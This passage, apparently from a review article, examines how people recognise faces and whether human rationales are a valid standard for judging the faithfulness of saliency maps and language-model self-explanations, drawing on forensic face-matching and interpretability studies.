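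*Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* (Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between gaze and performance. A hundred students studied 12 faces and then tried to pick each one out of a line-up of six. In nine of the line-ups, the researchers copied the target's eyes, nose or mouth onto all six faces, so that this feature could not help to tell them apart. In the other three, they pasted one of each face's own features back onto it, to control for the effects of editing. Students did not look measurably less at the shared feature, and how much they looked at it did not predict their accuracy. Yet they were more accurate in line-ups with a shared feature than in the control line-ups.

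*Information sampling differences supporting superior face identity processing ability* describes a partial remedy, a display that shows only a small area around the point where a person is looking, so they cannot use a distant feature without looking at it. Trained examiners and people with exceptional face recognition both sampled more of the face than ordinary participants. Researchers still cannot tell whether a person used everything they looked at, and the display restricts vision in much the same way as Bubbles.

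In a reveal task, participants choose which parts of a hidden face to uncover. If they uncover only an ear and then identify the face more often than chance, they must have used the ear, because they could see nothing else. But they choose the ear before seeing it, based on what they expect to be useful, which may differ from what they would use if they could see the whole face.

### What recognition depends on

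*Use of Face Information Varies Systematically From Developmental Prosopagnosics to Super-Recognizers* (Tardif et al., 2019) used Bubbles to test how 112 people identified famous faces online. Five had developmental prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces, and eight were super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at it. The better people were at recognising faces, the more they used fine detail in the eyes and mouth. The correlation was strong and held for two independent measures of ability.

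A map of "human" feature use therefore depends on how skilled the humans are. A map made mostly from weak recognisers would put less weight on the eyes than one made from strong recognisers, even if it measured their feature use perfectly. People with different levels of skill may also use different strategies. *Face Feature Change Detection Ability in Developmental Prosopagnosia and Super-Recognisers* (2024) reports that super-recognisers were faster and more accurate than other people at noticing that a nose had changed between two pictures, and interprets this as a different strategy. The finding does not contradict the Bubbles result, because spotting an altered nose is a different task from naming a celebrity.

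Bubbles can show that the mouth matters without showing which of its properties matter. Naphtali Abudarham and Galit Yovel addressed this in experiments published in 2016 and 2019. Participants first compared pairs of faces on 20 features, judging for example which face had thicker lips or closer-set eyes. They detected some differences well even when the two heads faced in different directions. The researchers then replaced features in photographs with features from other people, to see which replacements changed who the person appeared to be. *Developmental prosopagnosics and super recognizers rely on the same facial features* (Abudarham, Bate and colleagues, 2021) summarises and extends these experiments.

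| Critical features (replacing them changed the identity) | Non-critical features (replacing them did not) |
|---|---|
| Lip thickness | Mouth size |
| Eye colour and eye shape | Distance between the eyes |
| Eyebrow thickness | Nose size |
| Hair | Face proportions and skin colour |

The researchers matched the two sets of changes for how much they altered the image, so the critical changes were not simply bigger. The result also fits Burton and colleagues' argument that people do not recognise familiar faces by the distances between features.

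In the 2021 study, 33 super-recognisers and 36 other people tried to name ten celebrities whose photographs had up to five altered features. Even super-recognisers could hardly recognise celebrities they knew well when four or five critical features were changed, but they still recognised most of them when the same number of non-critical features were changed. The researchers always added the changes in the same order, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of each feature. An earlier experiment that reversed the order gave similar results for ordinary participants and suggested that hair had the largest effect.

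These experiments are good evidence of use because changing the feature changed the answer. They also expose a weakness in rationales that consist of marked regions. An annotator who circles the mouth could mean the thickness of the lips or the width of the mouth. If the annotator relied on lip thickness and a face matcher relied on mouth width, their explanations could mark the same pixels.

### Using the body and reporting the face

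*Unaware Person Recognition From the Body When Face Identification Fails* (Rice, Phillips and colleagues, 2013) provides the most direct comparison of reported and measured use. Participants saw two photographs, each showing a face and upper body, and decided whether they showed the same person. The researchers had used face-recognition software to find pairs in which the faces were almost no help. Some pairs showed different people who looked very similar, while others showed one person who looked very different in each picture.

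Participants who saw only the faces performed close to chance. NIST's *Not Just a Pretty Face* (2013) reports that accuracy was above chance, and the same, whether participants saw the original photographs or versions with the faces masked. The faces had therefore contributed nothing to the participants' success. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Identifying People by Their Bodies When Faces Are No Help* reports that participants, when asked which features they had used, named the nose, face shape, ears, mouth and eyes, and rated these above the body. Eye tracking showed that they had looked relatively more at the body when it was more useful than the face for identification.

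In this experiment, participants adapted to the pictures by relying on the body, the most useful feature, but reported that they had used the face. Nisbett and Wilson would predict this, since people generally believe that they recognise each other by their faces. If the participants had marked rationales, they would presumably have marked the faces.

The participants may have studied the faces, found nothing decisive and then gone by the person's build. If so, "I used the nose" would accurately describe what they tried, but not what produced their correct answers. The researchers also chose pictures in which the usual cue fails. On ordinary photographs, the same people might say "the face" and be right, even if they were only repeating a common belief. The experiment shows that people can fail to report a large change in the cues they use, but it doesn't show how often their reports are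 wrong under ordinary conditions.

### Useful features that people overlook

In *Evaluating the feature comparison strategy for forensic face identification*, Towler, White and Kemp (2017) studied ordinary people and facial examiners, who compare photographs of faces for a living. Participants rated the similarity of 11 facial features in two photographs on a scale from 1 to 5, then decided whether the photographs showed the same person. A feature counted as diagnostic to the extent that its ratings separated matching pairs from non-matching ones.

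According to the more detailed account in *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (Towler, Keshwa and colleagues, 2021), examiners scored 89% and novices 78%. The most diagnostic features for examiners were the ears and facial marks such as scars, moles and freckles, and examiners also reported using these most. Novices gave ears and marks middling ratings and rated the eyes and face shape highest.

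The study measured which features people reported using and how useful those features were, but not which features they actually used. It therefore does not show that examiners know better than novices which features they use. A novice who seldom looked at ears and said so would have given an accurate report while missing good evidence. The 2021 article calls the participants' answers ratings of how "useful" the features were, although participants rated how much they used each feature, from "never" to "all the time".

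The training experiments suggest that this is roughly what happened. Some participants spent a few minutes learning to rely on ears and facial marks. Others learned to rely on the mouth and the shape of the face, the two least diagnostic features for examiners, and a control group read about resolving conflicts. In the first experiment, with 60 students, the score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a participant rates a random matching pair as more likely to be the same person than a random non-matching pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The second experiment tested 121 people online. For that experiment, the table shows the percentage they got right on a standard test with good photographs.

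| Training | First experiment, before and after | Second experiment, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ears and facial marks | 0.83, 0.88 | 81%, 86% |
| Face shape and mouth | 0.82, 0.83 | 81%, 74% |
| Conflict resolution | 0.87, 0.85 | 79%, 76% |

Telling the novices to look at ears and marks would hardly have helped if they had already been making full use of them. Given the improvement, the novices may well have been right that they did not use ears much, although they had underrated how useful ears were.

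People had little idea whether the training worked. In the second experiment, 86% of those who learned to rely on face shape and the mouth said that their accuracy had improved, although it fell by seven points. However, the researchers asked before the final test, so participants were predicting an improvement they could not yet have observed. The first experiment asked a similar question after the final test, and 70% of the group with useful training and 65% of the group with useless training said it had made the task easier. Neither group had received any feedback, but the first experiment is still the better evidence that people cannot tell whether a change of features has helped them.

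The ears are not always useful for matching faces. Megreya and Bindemann (2018), in *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, asked 60 students in Qatar to match photographs of Arab men, then told each student to concentrate on one feature and tested them on new pairs. Accuracy rose from 82% to 90% among students told to concentrate on the eyebrows and fell from 83% to 75% among those told to concentrate on the ears. Concentrating on the eyes made no reliable difference, and none of the instructions improved the matching of Caucasian faces.

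Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022), in *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, could not reproduce these results online with a different set of photographs. They suggest that a brief instruction may not reliably help unless the chosen feature is informative about identity in the particular photographs used. The original photographs of each person were also greyscale and taken on the same occasion, while the first experiment by Towler and colleagues tested the training on colour photographs taken on different days. A ranking of useful features may depend as much on the set of photographs as on faces themselves.

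### A different best feature for each pair

Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Use of Facial Features Supports Face Identity Processing*, show how much the usefulness of facial features varies even within one collection. Ears were the most diagnostic feature overall but the best single feature for only 22% of the decisions. Eyes were second overall and the best for 14%. Someone who always used ears would therefore usually overlook a better feature.

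Which features are useful also depends on whether the two photographs show the same person. *Supplementary Materials for 'Flexible use of facial features supports face identity processing'* lists how often each feature was informative enough to count as diagnostic, among the 68 pairs with at least one such feature. Eyes were diagnostic in 53% of matching pairs but 17% of non-matching pairs, and mouths in 6% of matching pairs and 19% of non-matching pairs. Similar eyes were apparently good evidence that two photographs showed the same person, but eyes helped much less in telling two people apart. Pooling rationales from both kinds of pair would hide this difference.

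The supplement also describes an experiment in which 37 students matched faces with boxes drawn around certain features. For half the pairs, the boxes marked the pair's most diagnostic features. For the rest, they marked features that suggested the wrong answer, such as dissimilar mouths in two photographs of one person. The students' AUC was 0.89 with the diagnostic boxes and 0.77 with the misleading ones. The experiment did not test the same pairs without boxes, so the gap combines the benefit of the diagnostic boxes with the harm of the misleading ones.

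The students then matched new faces without any boxes. Their AUC was 0.76, slightly lower than the 0.79 they had scored on unguided faces at the start. This shows that pointing out useful features in some faces does not teach people to match other faces better. Other researchers have taken the result to mean that people cannot identify the diagnostic features for themselves, but the students only matched faces and were never asked to name the best features.

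Other experiments in the same study had more favourable results. People who were more aware of the diagnostic features in a particular pair of faces, and who looked at them more, matched faces more accurately. So people can identify useful features to some extent, and some do it much better than others. This awareness of the evidence is the right kind for a rationale that serves as a justification, but a person could have it without knowing what had caused their own decision.

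### Specialists who choose what to see

Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, tested how well specialists choose features. They cite the experiment with faces and bodies as a reason to distrust surveys, and used a reveal task instead. The 27 participants worked for US federal agencies and had training or experience in comparing faces. On each of 24 trials, participants saw uncovered photographs of two similar-looking people and a fully covered photograph of one of them. They uncovered the third photograph one feature at a time to decide which person it showed.

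Fourteen specialists chose which of nine features to uncover: cheeks, chin, ears, eyes, eyebrows, forehead, neck, nose and mouth. The other 13 had only a "Reveal" button, which uncovered features in a fixed order. The researchers set that order by asking 34 non-specialists how similar each feature looked in the two visible people. The button began with the most different feature on half the trials and the most similar on the other half. The table shows how many features the specialists uncovered before deciding.

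| Who set the order | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist | 76% | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| The researchers, most different feature first | 55% | 28% | 8% | 6% |
| The researchers, most similar feature first | 35% | 37% | 16% | 8% |

Accuracy was high under all three arrangements and did not reliably depend on how many features the specialists uncovered. They uncovered more when the first feature looked much the same in both people, so they seem to have sensed when the evidence was too weak. Judging whether evidence is sufficient is a kind of self-knowledge, but it does not require knowing which details of an ear were convincing.

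The 76% partly reflects the scoring. A correct answer earned 100 points and a wrong one lost 200, a difference of 300. The first feature was free, and each further feature deducted 30 points. Uncovering a second feature was therefore worthwhile only if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. Decisions made from ears alone were correct 93% of the time, so a second feature could have raised that chance by at most 7 points. Stopping after the ear was a good strategy in the game, but this does not mean that specialists would or should stop there in a criminal case.

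Specialists chose ears far more often than any other feature, and ears accounted for 74% of the correct decisions they made after choosing a single feature. Among the other features, specialists were not clearly more accurate with the ones they chose more often. Across the nine features, the correlation between frequency of choice and accuracy was 0.24 (p = 0.53).

This is weak evidence that specialists choose badly. With only nine features, a correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. Some of the accuracy figures also come from very few trials. For example, the chin was the only visible feature on three trials, and the answer was wrong each time.

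The forehead had the highest accuracy, 94%, but specialists rarely chose it. Hahn and colleagues suggest that they may not realise how useful the forehead and hairline are. But the 95% confidence interval extends down to 71%, which is what 16 correct answers out of 17 would give. One more error would have put the forehead's accuracy below that of the ears. The accuracy figures also exclude trials on which the specialist was unsure after seeing the forehead and uncovered another feature, so 94% may overstate how often the forehead is enough.

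An average over all the faces also misses any skill at choosing the right feature for a particular pair. Specialists sensibly uncovered a feature less often when it looked similar in the two visible people. If they chose the nose only when the ears were too alike to help, those pairs would tend to be difficult, and the nose would get a low accuracy score even if it was the best available choice each time.

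The experiment had no novice group, so it can't show that a preference for ears is specific to specialists, though their training often emphasises ears. The preferred feature could also easily change with a different set of photographs. The researchers chose especially difficult faces, mostly Caucasian and East Asian, and the eyes were small in many of the photographs. They also left out scars and moles, which are among the most diagnostic features for examiners.

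No one asked the specialists which features they had used. The experiment compares the features they chose with the features that served them best, so it does not directly test whether their verbal reports would be true. Choosing an ear is more like predicting that ears will be useful than reporting that one used them. The specialists certainly used the ear on trials where they saw nothing else, but the researchers know this because they had hidden the other features.

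### Whether measured maps should replace reports

Only the experiment with faces and bodies directly compared the features people used with the features they said they used, and the reports were badly wrong. The studies of training, guidance and specialists mainly show that people do not always know which features are most useful. The evidence against people's reports of the features they use therefore rests mainly on one experiment, but no comparable evidence supports such reports for faces.

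A researcher who wants to know what people generally rely on to recognise a face should use measurements. If accuracy drops when the eyes are hidden, that is evidence that the eyes matter, whatever people believe. Reports can suggest what to test, and they sometimes contain information that a map of marked regions would leave out. In the line-up experiment by Pennekamp and colleagues, 44% of the students mentioned no specific features when asked about their strategy, and one had picked whichever face looked most familiar. That is a reasonable answer, but an annotation tool that required every student to mark a region would have recorded a false one.

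Measured maps need to be labelled with how they were made. The celebrity experiments point to eyes, mouths and hair, while the experiments with strangers often point to ears. The tasks and photographs differed, so neither list describes how people recognise faces in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Do We Recognize Faces?* describes an experiment in which even the same participant might recognise one face from a local detail and the next from the face as a whole, depending on where they looked first. An average over hundreds of trials would blend the two approaches.

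This makes it hard to replace the rationale for an individual picture. To measure what one person used in one glance, a researcher would have to show them the same pair again with different parts hidden, but by then they would remember the pair. The alternative is to show the pair to many people, once each, with different parts hidden. If seeing the left eye raised accuracy from 65% to 85%, as in the invented Bubbles example, a researcher would need roughly 140 people per pair of photographs to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The resulting map would describe the group and, like a pooled map of marks, could hide a split within it.

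## Plausibility and faithfulness: whether the model relies on what people rely on

A researcher who overcame all these difficulties would know exactly which parts of two photographs led someone to say they showed the same man, but not which parts a face matcher used to reach the same answer. Judging the matcher's saliency map by the person's reasons assumes that the matcher relied on the same parts, and better rationales do not support that assumption.

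### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap between plausibility and faithfulness with a system in which one component makes the decision and another writes the explanation. If developers train the second component on human-written explanations, its output will read like a person's explanation, but that training does not ensure that the output reflects how the first component decides.

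They worry, for example, about a judge who consults a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. If the program relies on the defendant's address but the explanation mentions earlier convictions, the judge may act on a reason that played no part in the prediction. A strange explanation would at least make the judge suspicious, so a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome.

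Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment of the explanation. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. The tests should not use correct labels either, because a method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and someone who knows the right label will expect to see evidence for it. By this standard, the common practice of scoring explanations only on pictures the model labels correctly leaves out the cases where people's expectations are most likely to mislead them.

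Experimenters can sometimes know the right explanation, because they can plant a cue and confirm that a model depends on it. But people who mark photographs for an overlap score don't know what the model depends on.

An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted punctuation unconvincing, reject those predictions and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its prediction.

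Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that many tests of explanations assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Applied to a person and a classifier, this assumption would imply that a classifier that predicts the right labels must be using the evidence that people use.

They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than demand perfection. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. If faithfulness is graded, a method could be good enough for one model or type of input and not for another. This makes overlap scores easier to defend, because it is enough to show that methods which agree more with people tend to describe models better.

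### A stamp in the corner

An invented example shows how that can fail. A company trains a classifier to tell photographs of its staff from photographs of visitors. The office camera prints a small stamp in the corner of every staff photograph, and the classifier has learned to rely on it. The stamp is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what people mean by the label.

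Suppose an image is divided into 100 cells and the stamp fills four of them. A person who recognises a colleague in the image marks 20 cells of the face. A faithful saliency map marks the four stamp cells, none of which the person marked, so it scores 0 for overlap.

Another method marks the same 25 central cells on every picture without using the model. Photographers usually put the face in the middle, so 18 of these cells are also among the person's 20. Together the method and the person mark 25 + 20 − 18 = 27 cells, which gives an IoU of 18/27, or 0.67.

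| Map | Cells in common with the person | IoU | F1 | Model's answer when the marked cells are covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful map, 4 stamp cells | 0 | 0 | 0 | Changes from "staff" to "visitor" |
| Fixed map, 25 central cells | 18 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Stays "staff" |

The face is a good justification for the label and may be exactly what the person used, but the map that is wrong about the model still gets the higher overlap score.

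Using more pictures does not necessarily help. Suppose only some of the staff photographs have a stamp, and in the others the model relies on the face, using exactly the 20 cells that the person marks. The faithful method then scores 1 on the unstamped photographs and 0 on the stamped ones, while the fixed map scores 0.67 on all of them. The faithful method has the higher average score only if the model relies on the face in more than two-thirds of the photographs.

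Even that makes the overlap score look better than it is. If the model needs only 10 of the person's 20 cells, a faithful map gets an IoU of 10/20, or 0.5. The fixed map would then score higher, even though the model never used a stamp.

### One score with two causes

The faithful map scored 0 because of what the model had learned, not because of a fault in the explanation method. Jin and colleagues make the general point that an overlap score depends both on which features the model uses and on how well the method reveals them. They compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should show what is in the sky whether or not the astronomer expected it. They distinguish three cases, according to what the researcher can change.

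Developers can keep the explanation method fixed and train the model to produce maps that agree with human rationales. The method is no better than before, but if it is faithful, a higher agreement score means that the model has learned to use more of the evidence that people use, and it may make fewer mistakes as a result.

Developers may also train the model and the explanation method together, for example when the method is itself a neural network. A higher score could then come from either one, and developers cannot tell which from the score alone.

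In the remaining case, the model stays the same and researchers choose or adjust the explanation method, as they do whenever they use overlap scores to compare methods on one model. Any improvement in the score must then come from the method, but it means only that the explanation resembles the human rationale more closely. For the stamp classifier, replacing the faithful map with the fixed map raises the score from 0 to 0.67 but makes the explanation worse.

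Jin and colleagues also tested a practical consequence by applying 16 explanation methods to models that grade brain tumours from scans. Methods that agreed more with the marked tumours on average also more often produced convincing explanations for wrong answers. This is nearly true by definition, because a method that makes all its explanations more convincing also does so when the model is wrong. It is still harmful, because these explanations are the most likely to lead a doctor to make a mistake.

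However, they go too far when they argue that agreement with people cannot indicate faithfulness because the two scores are statistically independent once the explanation is known. If two thermometers in a room have unrelated errors, one reading helps predict the other only when the true temperature is unknown. Similarly, a researcher who compares methods is comparing different explanations, so one score can still help predict the other. If the model and the person rely on the same evidence, the map closer to the person's will usually also describe the model more accurately.

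Dembinsky and colleagues explain why a single map is hard to interpret. A convincing map may mean that the model and the explanation method both work well, or that both have failed and their errors cancel out, as with the fixed map of the stamp classifier. An odd map may correctly show that a model is bad, or it may misrepresent a good one. Someone who judges a map by its appearance reaches the right conclusion only when the model and the method both work.

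Some researchers use the comparison to judge the model instead. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) presents a set of tests for explanations of graph neural networks, which process linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. It uses agreement with human rationales to measure whether the model is right for the right reasons, and other tests to judge the explanation method. This is a better use of the score, but only if other evidence has shown that the method is faithful. Otherwise a model could score well because the method produced human-like reasons that the model didn't use.

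### When a missed region is a warning

The strongest case for overlap scores holds even if models do not resemble people in general. For example, a model might correctly name the digit in 99% of photographs that each show one printed digit on a plain wall, with nothing else in them related to the answer. The model must be using the digit, so we can tell without looking inside it that a saliency map highlighting only a distant corner of the wall is almost certainly wrong.

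The argument is sound, but it depends on several conditions, including that the marked region contains all the evidence for the label. Even with the printed digits, part of the evidence is bare wall, because the gaps in a 3 distinguish it from an 8. The condition often fails with natural pictures. The water around a boat helps identify it, and a mammogram can contain signs of cancer outside the lesion.

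The model also has to be accurate on pictures without a shortcut. Even if the stamp classifier were right on 99% of photographs from the same cameras, that would not be evidence that it uses faces. Its accuracy on photographs without a stamp, or with the stamp on the wrong group, would be much more informative.

Finally, the accuracy has to be too high for guessing to explain. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and a model that does not use the region can only guess. If it uses the region in a share u of the pictures, its accuracy can be at most

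u + ½(1 − u)

For an accuracy of 90%, u must be at least 0.8, so up to a fifth of the maps could leave the region out and still be accurate. Excluding wrong answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Out of 100 pictures, the model might use the region and answer correctly in 80, then guess in the other 20 and get 10 right. In that case, 10 of its 90 correct answers, or one in nine, would be lucky guesses.

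When these conditions hold, a map that misses the region is suspect. But covering the region is only weak evidence for a map, because a fixed map of the image centre may cover it too. The argument also gives no reason to prefer maps with more overlap, since the model might need only a small part of the region. It therefore justifies a check like the pointing game, with a suitable baseline, but not a ranking of methods by IoU.

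The conditions are also hard to confirm for real data. Rathee and colleagues point out that even when experimenters put the evidence into the data, they cannot always be sure that the model used it. Someone scoring maps for ordinary photographs knows much less and has to rely on general evidence about whether models and people use similar cues.

### Face networks that respond to human cues

Some of the best evidence of similarity comes from faces. In *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features*, Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel (2021) reused the altered photographs from the experiments on critical features. Each of 25 people had one picture with altered critical features, such as lip thickness, and another with altered non-critical features. The researchers measured how far each change moved the face's embedding.

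One network was trained to identify 1,000 people from 300,000 photographs, and another of the same design was trained to name objects. On a standard face-matching test, the face network scored 96.5%, close to the 97.5% that people score, while the object network scored 69.8%.

Changing the critical features moved the embedding further than changing the non-critical ones, and this difference was larger in the face network than in the object network. The pixels alone showed no such difference. Retraining only the last few layers of the object network on faces produced much the same pattern as full training on faces. The face network still differed reliably from people, though by much less than the object network.

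This is good evidence for the premise because it comes from changing the faces and measuring how people and networks responded, not from self-reports or saliency maps. But the researchers changed several features together and averaged over the 25 faces, so the result shows that the network is sensitive to this set of features without showing which of them decided a particular match. A saliency map is supposed to identify those features.

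The results in Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole's *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024) are harder to reconcile with human perception. They altered photographs of 48 women by moving the eyes closer together or further apart, moving the mouth up or down, or replacing the eyes or mouth with another woman's. Two face networks of different designs responded more to changes in spacing than to replaced features, especially when the mouth had moved. Burton and colleagues' evidence suggests that people recognise familiar faces despite large changes in spacing, and Abudarham and colleagues classed the distance between the eyes as a non-critical feature.

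The size of the changes may account for part of the conflict. The researchers adjusted the spacing by eye until the change was just noticeable, and these changes altered more pixels than the new features did. But the difference was larger in the networks' responses than in the pixels, so the pixels can't explain all of it. Because no people judged the same pictures, the study can't show that people would have responded differently.

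Other studies compare networks and people by what makes recognition harder. Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the inversion effect, an advantage for upright faces over upside-down ones, in a network that identifies faces. Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, later studied how the effect develops. They trained 1,224 networks on different numbers of upright faces and measured how much better each network matched upright faces than upside-down ones.

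| Photographs used in training | Upright AUC minus upside-down AUC |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.001 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.006 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 0.180 |

The networks improved steadily with upright faces and hardly at all with upside-down ones, much as children do as they grow up. *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features*, by Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues, had used the same networks and found that sensitivity to the critical features depends on both how many people a network learns and how many photographs it sees of each.

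The inversion effect supports the premise less strongly than the experiment with altered features does. Guy and colleagues cite studies in which networks trained on upside-down faces did better with upside-down faces, so the effect mainly reflects what a network was trained on. Two systems could both have trouble with inverted faces and still use different parts of upright ones.

### Image classifiers that became more accurate and less human

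Results for everyday objects are less encouraging. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel and colleagues compared maps from ClickMe players with gradient-based saliency maps from 84 networks. They divided each network's correlation with the players by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players, so a score of 100% would mean a network agreed with the players as well as they agreed with each other.

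| Network | Correct labels on ImageNet | Agreement with ClickMe players |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet33 | 63.0% | 22% |
| DenseNet121 | Between the other two | 38%, the highest of the 84 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.8%, the highest of the 84 | 22% |

Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. Even DenseNet121's 38% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.25 before the adjustment. People mostly marked the faces of animals and the useful parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks' maps included more of the surroundings.

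Fel and colleagues also used the average of all the ClickMe maps as the explanation for every picture. This average is brightest near the centre and, like the fixed map in the stamp example, contains no information about any network. Only 42 of the 84 networks had saliency maps that matched the human maps better than this average did. A researcher who judged explanations by overlap alone would have had no reason to prefer the other 42 networks' saliency maps to a single fixed image.

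As with any overlap score, the more accurate networks may score lower because they use different features from people, or because gradient-based maps describe those networks badly. Fel and colleagues' other experiment helps to separate these explanations because it uses no saliency maps. The researchers showed 199 people and the networks pictures with between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels visible. Each had to classify the pictures by whether they contained an animal, and people had about half a second to answer. The researchers then compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the picture was visible. Again, the more accurate networks tended to be less like people, and BagNet33 was the most similar.

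In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of newer networks. Of these, 111 labelled pictures about as accurately as people, and four were more accurate. The network that best matched people's ClickMe maps accounted for about half the variation in them. It had been trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Agreement with the maps fell steeply among more accurate networks, some of which relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

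Researchers can also use a network's internal activity to predict how neurons recorded in monkeys' brains will respond to a picture. As networks became more accurate, these predictions similarly improved and then got worse. One network from 2023 was more accurate than people, but it predicted the neurons' responses no better than a much weaker network from 2019. This measure also does not use saliency maps, so the fall in agreement is unlikely to come only from poor explanations.

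The face results seem to show the opposite, because Abudarham and colleagues found that networks that matched faces more accurately were more sensitive to the critical features. But the main networks in their study were slightly less accurate than people, so they may belong to the earlier stage, when greater accuracy still brings greater similarity. The trend may not have continued in the best face matchers of 2026, which are much more accurate.

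Some of the newer image networks first learned from captioned pictures, but all of the newer networks had further training in choosing labels from ImageNet's fixed list. The results are therefore weak evidence about the general-purpose multimodal models that now answer open questions about pictures. Those models could be more like people because they learn from so much human language, or less like people because they can use a much wider range of cues.

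Fel and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the decline in image classifiers. The networks might have found useful evidence that people overlook, or they might be exploiting shortcuts in the pictures. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the networks, but it doesn't affect the validity of an overlap score. In both cases the human rationale is the wrong standard for judging what the network relied on, and it was a worse standard for the most accurate classifiers than for some of the weaker ones.

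### How training changes the answer

Training can make networks more like people. Fel and colleagues trained several networks both to label pictures correctly and to produce gradient-based maps that match those from ClickMe. In one of them, a vision transformer, agreement with the ClickMe maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy improved by about 4%.

Some of this rise is unsurprising, since the researchers trained the networks on what they measured. The networks might have learned to produce human-like gradients without changing much else. But they also became more like people in the animal experiment, which was not part of their training, so their decisions had changed as well as their maps. Jin and colleagues describe this as improving the model. It can be worth doing, but it does not make the gradient-based method more faithful.

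*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) shows that agreement also depends on the aim of training. A discriminative model learns to tell labels apart, while a generative model learns what the pictures are like. Models that combined the two aims matched people better than models with only one of them, on ClickMe and on every other comparison in the study. An explanation method's overlap score could therefore change when the model is trained differently, even if the method and the human rationales stay the same.

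Different cues can also occupy the same part of a picture, as the thickness of the lips and the width of the mouth do in a face. Strehle and colleagues describe research in which object classifiers relied more on surface texture, such as a cat's fur, than on the animal's outline. When a picture combines one object's shape with another's texture, people go by the shape about 96% of the time, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. A human rationale and a saliency map could therefore both cover the cat even though the person used its shape and the model used its fur.

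### Using human rationales as explanations

A more direct test is to treat the human rationale as an explanation of the model and see how well it works. Researchers have done this mainly with text, where words are easy to remove. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tried it on six datasets and four kinds of model, ranging from logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, to RoBERTa, a neural language model from 2019.

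The study measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is high if the model stays confident in its answer when it receives only the marked words. Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence when those words are removed. Both run from 0 to 1, and a rationale containing exactly what the model relied on should normally score high on both.

The human rationales did not do so reliably. On five of the six datasets, their sufficiency was lower with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or random forests, two simpler kinds of model, although RoBERTa was the most accurate. Their comprehensiveness was higher with RoBERTa, but still only about 0.3 to 0.5, and it was very low with the simpler models. Which model the rationales described better therefore depended on the measure.

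Individual examples show how people, models and the measures themselves can each be responsible.

| Text and human rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Reason for the low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abusive comment, with one of its insults marked | 1.0 | 0.001 | Another insult, which the annotator missed, was enough for the model |
| A claim about an album's release date, without the album's title marked | 0.005 | 0.224 | The annotator left out necessary information |
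| "Sits" and "laying", marked because they contradict each other | 0.002 | 0.999 | The model had not learned that these words alone show a contradiction |
| A harmless comment, with nothing marked | 0.971 | 0.0 | The model answers "no attack" even when it receives no text |

In the last example, the high sufficiency is as misleading as the low comprehensiveness, because the model gives the same answer by default when the rationale is empty. Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much better a rationale does than no text at all. After the correction, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than no text.

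Some of the low scores may come from the tests rather than the rationales. A model that relied on a few words in a full sentence may handle them badly on their own, because isolated words are not normal text. Even so, the results are a problem for anyone who treats human rationales as the correct explanations. A method with a perfect overlap score would mark the same words as people did, so it would get the same sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. If those scores are poor, perfect overlap does not guarantee faithfulness.

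### When a language model marks its own reasons

Language models can now produce rationales themselves, which gives researchers a new way to compare agreement and faithfulness. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four language models of the time to classify texts and then name the words that supported the answer. They compared these self-explanations with human rationales and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that works backwards through the network to divide responsibility for the output among the input words.

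On short English film reviews, the self-explanations of three of the models agreed fairly well with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.60. The fourth model's reached 0.32 to 0.35. LRP's agreement with people was at or slightly above chance. On news articles about forced labour, the self-explanations' kappa with people ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, and LRP's was again around zero.

An overlap score would therefore rate the self-explanations as much more plausible than LRP's explanations. But they were not consistently more faithful. When Brandl and Eberle hid the words that each source had identified, the model's confidence in its answer fell by similar amounts, and which source did better depended on the model and the task.

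Brandl and Eberle conclude that self-explanations are good explanations because they are more convincing than LRP and about as faithful. Their conclusion is reasonable for someone choosing between the two, but the similar faithfulness also means that the overlap score did not help identify the more faithful method.

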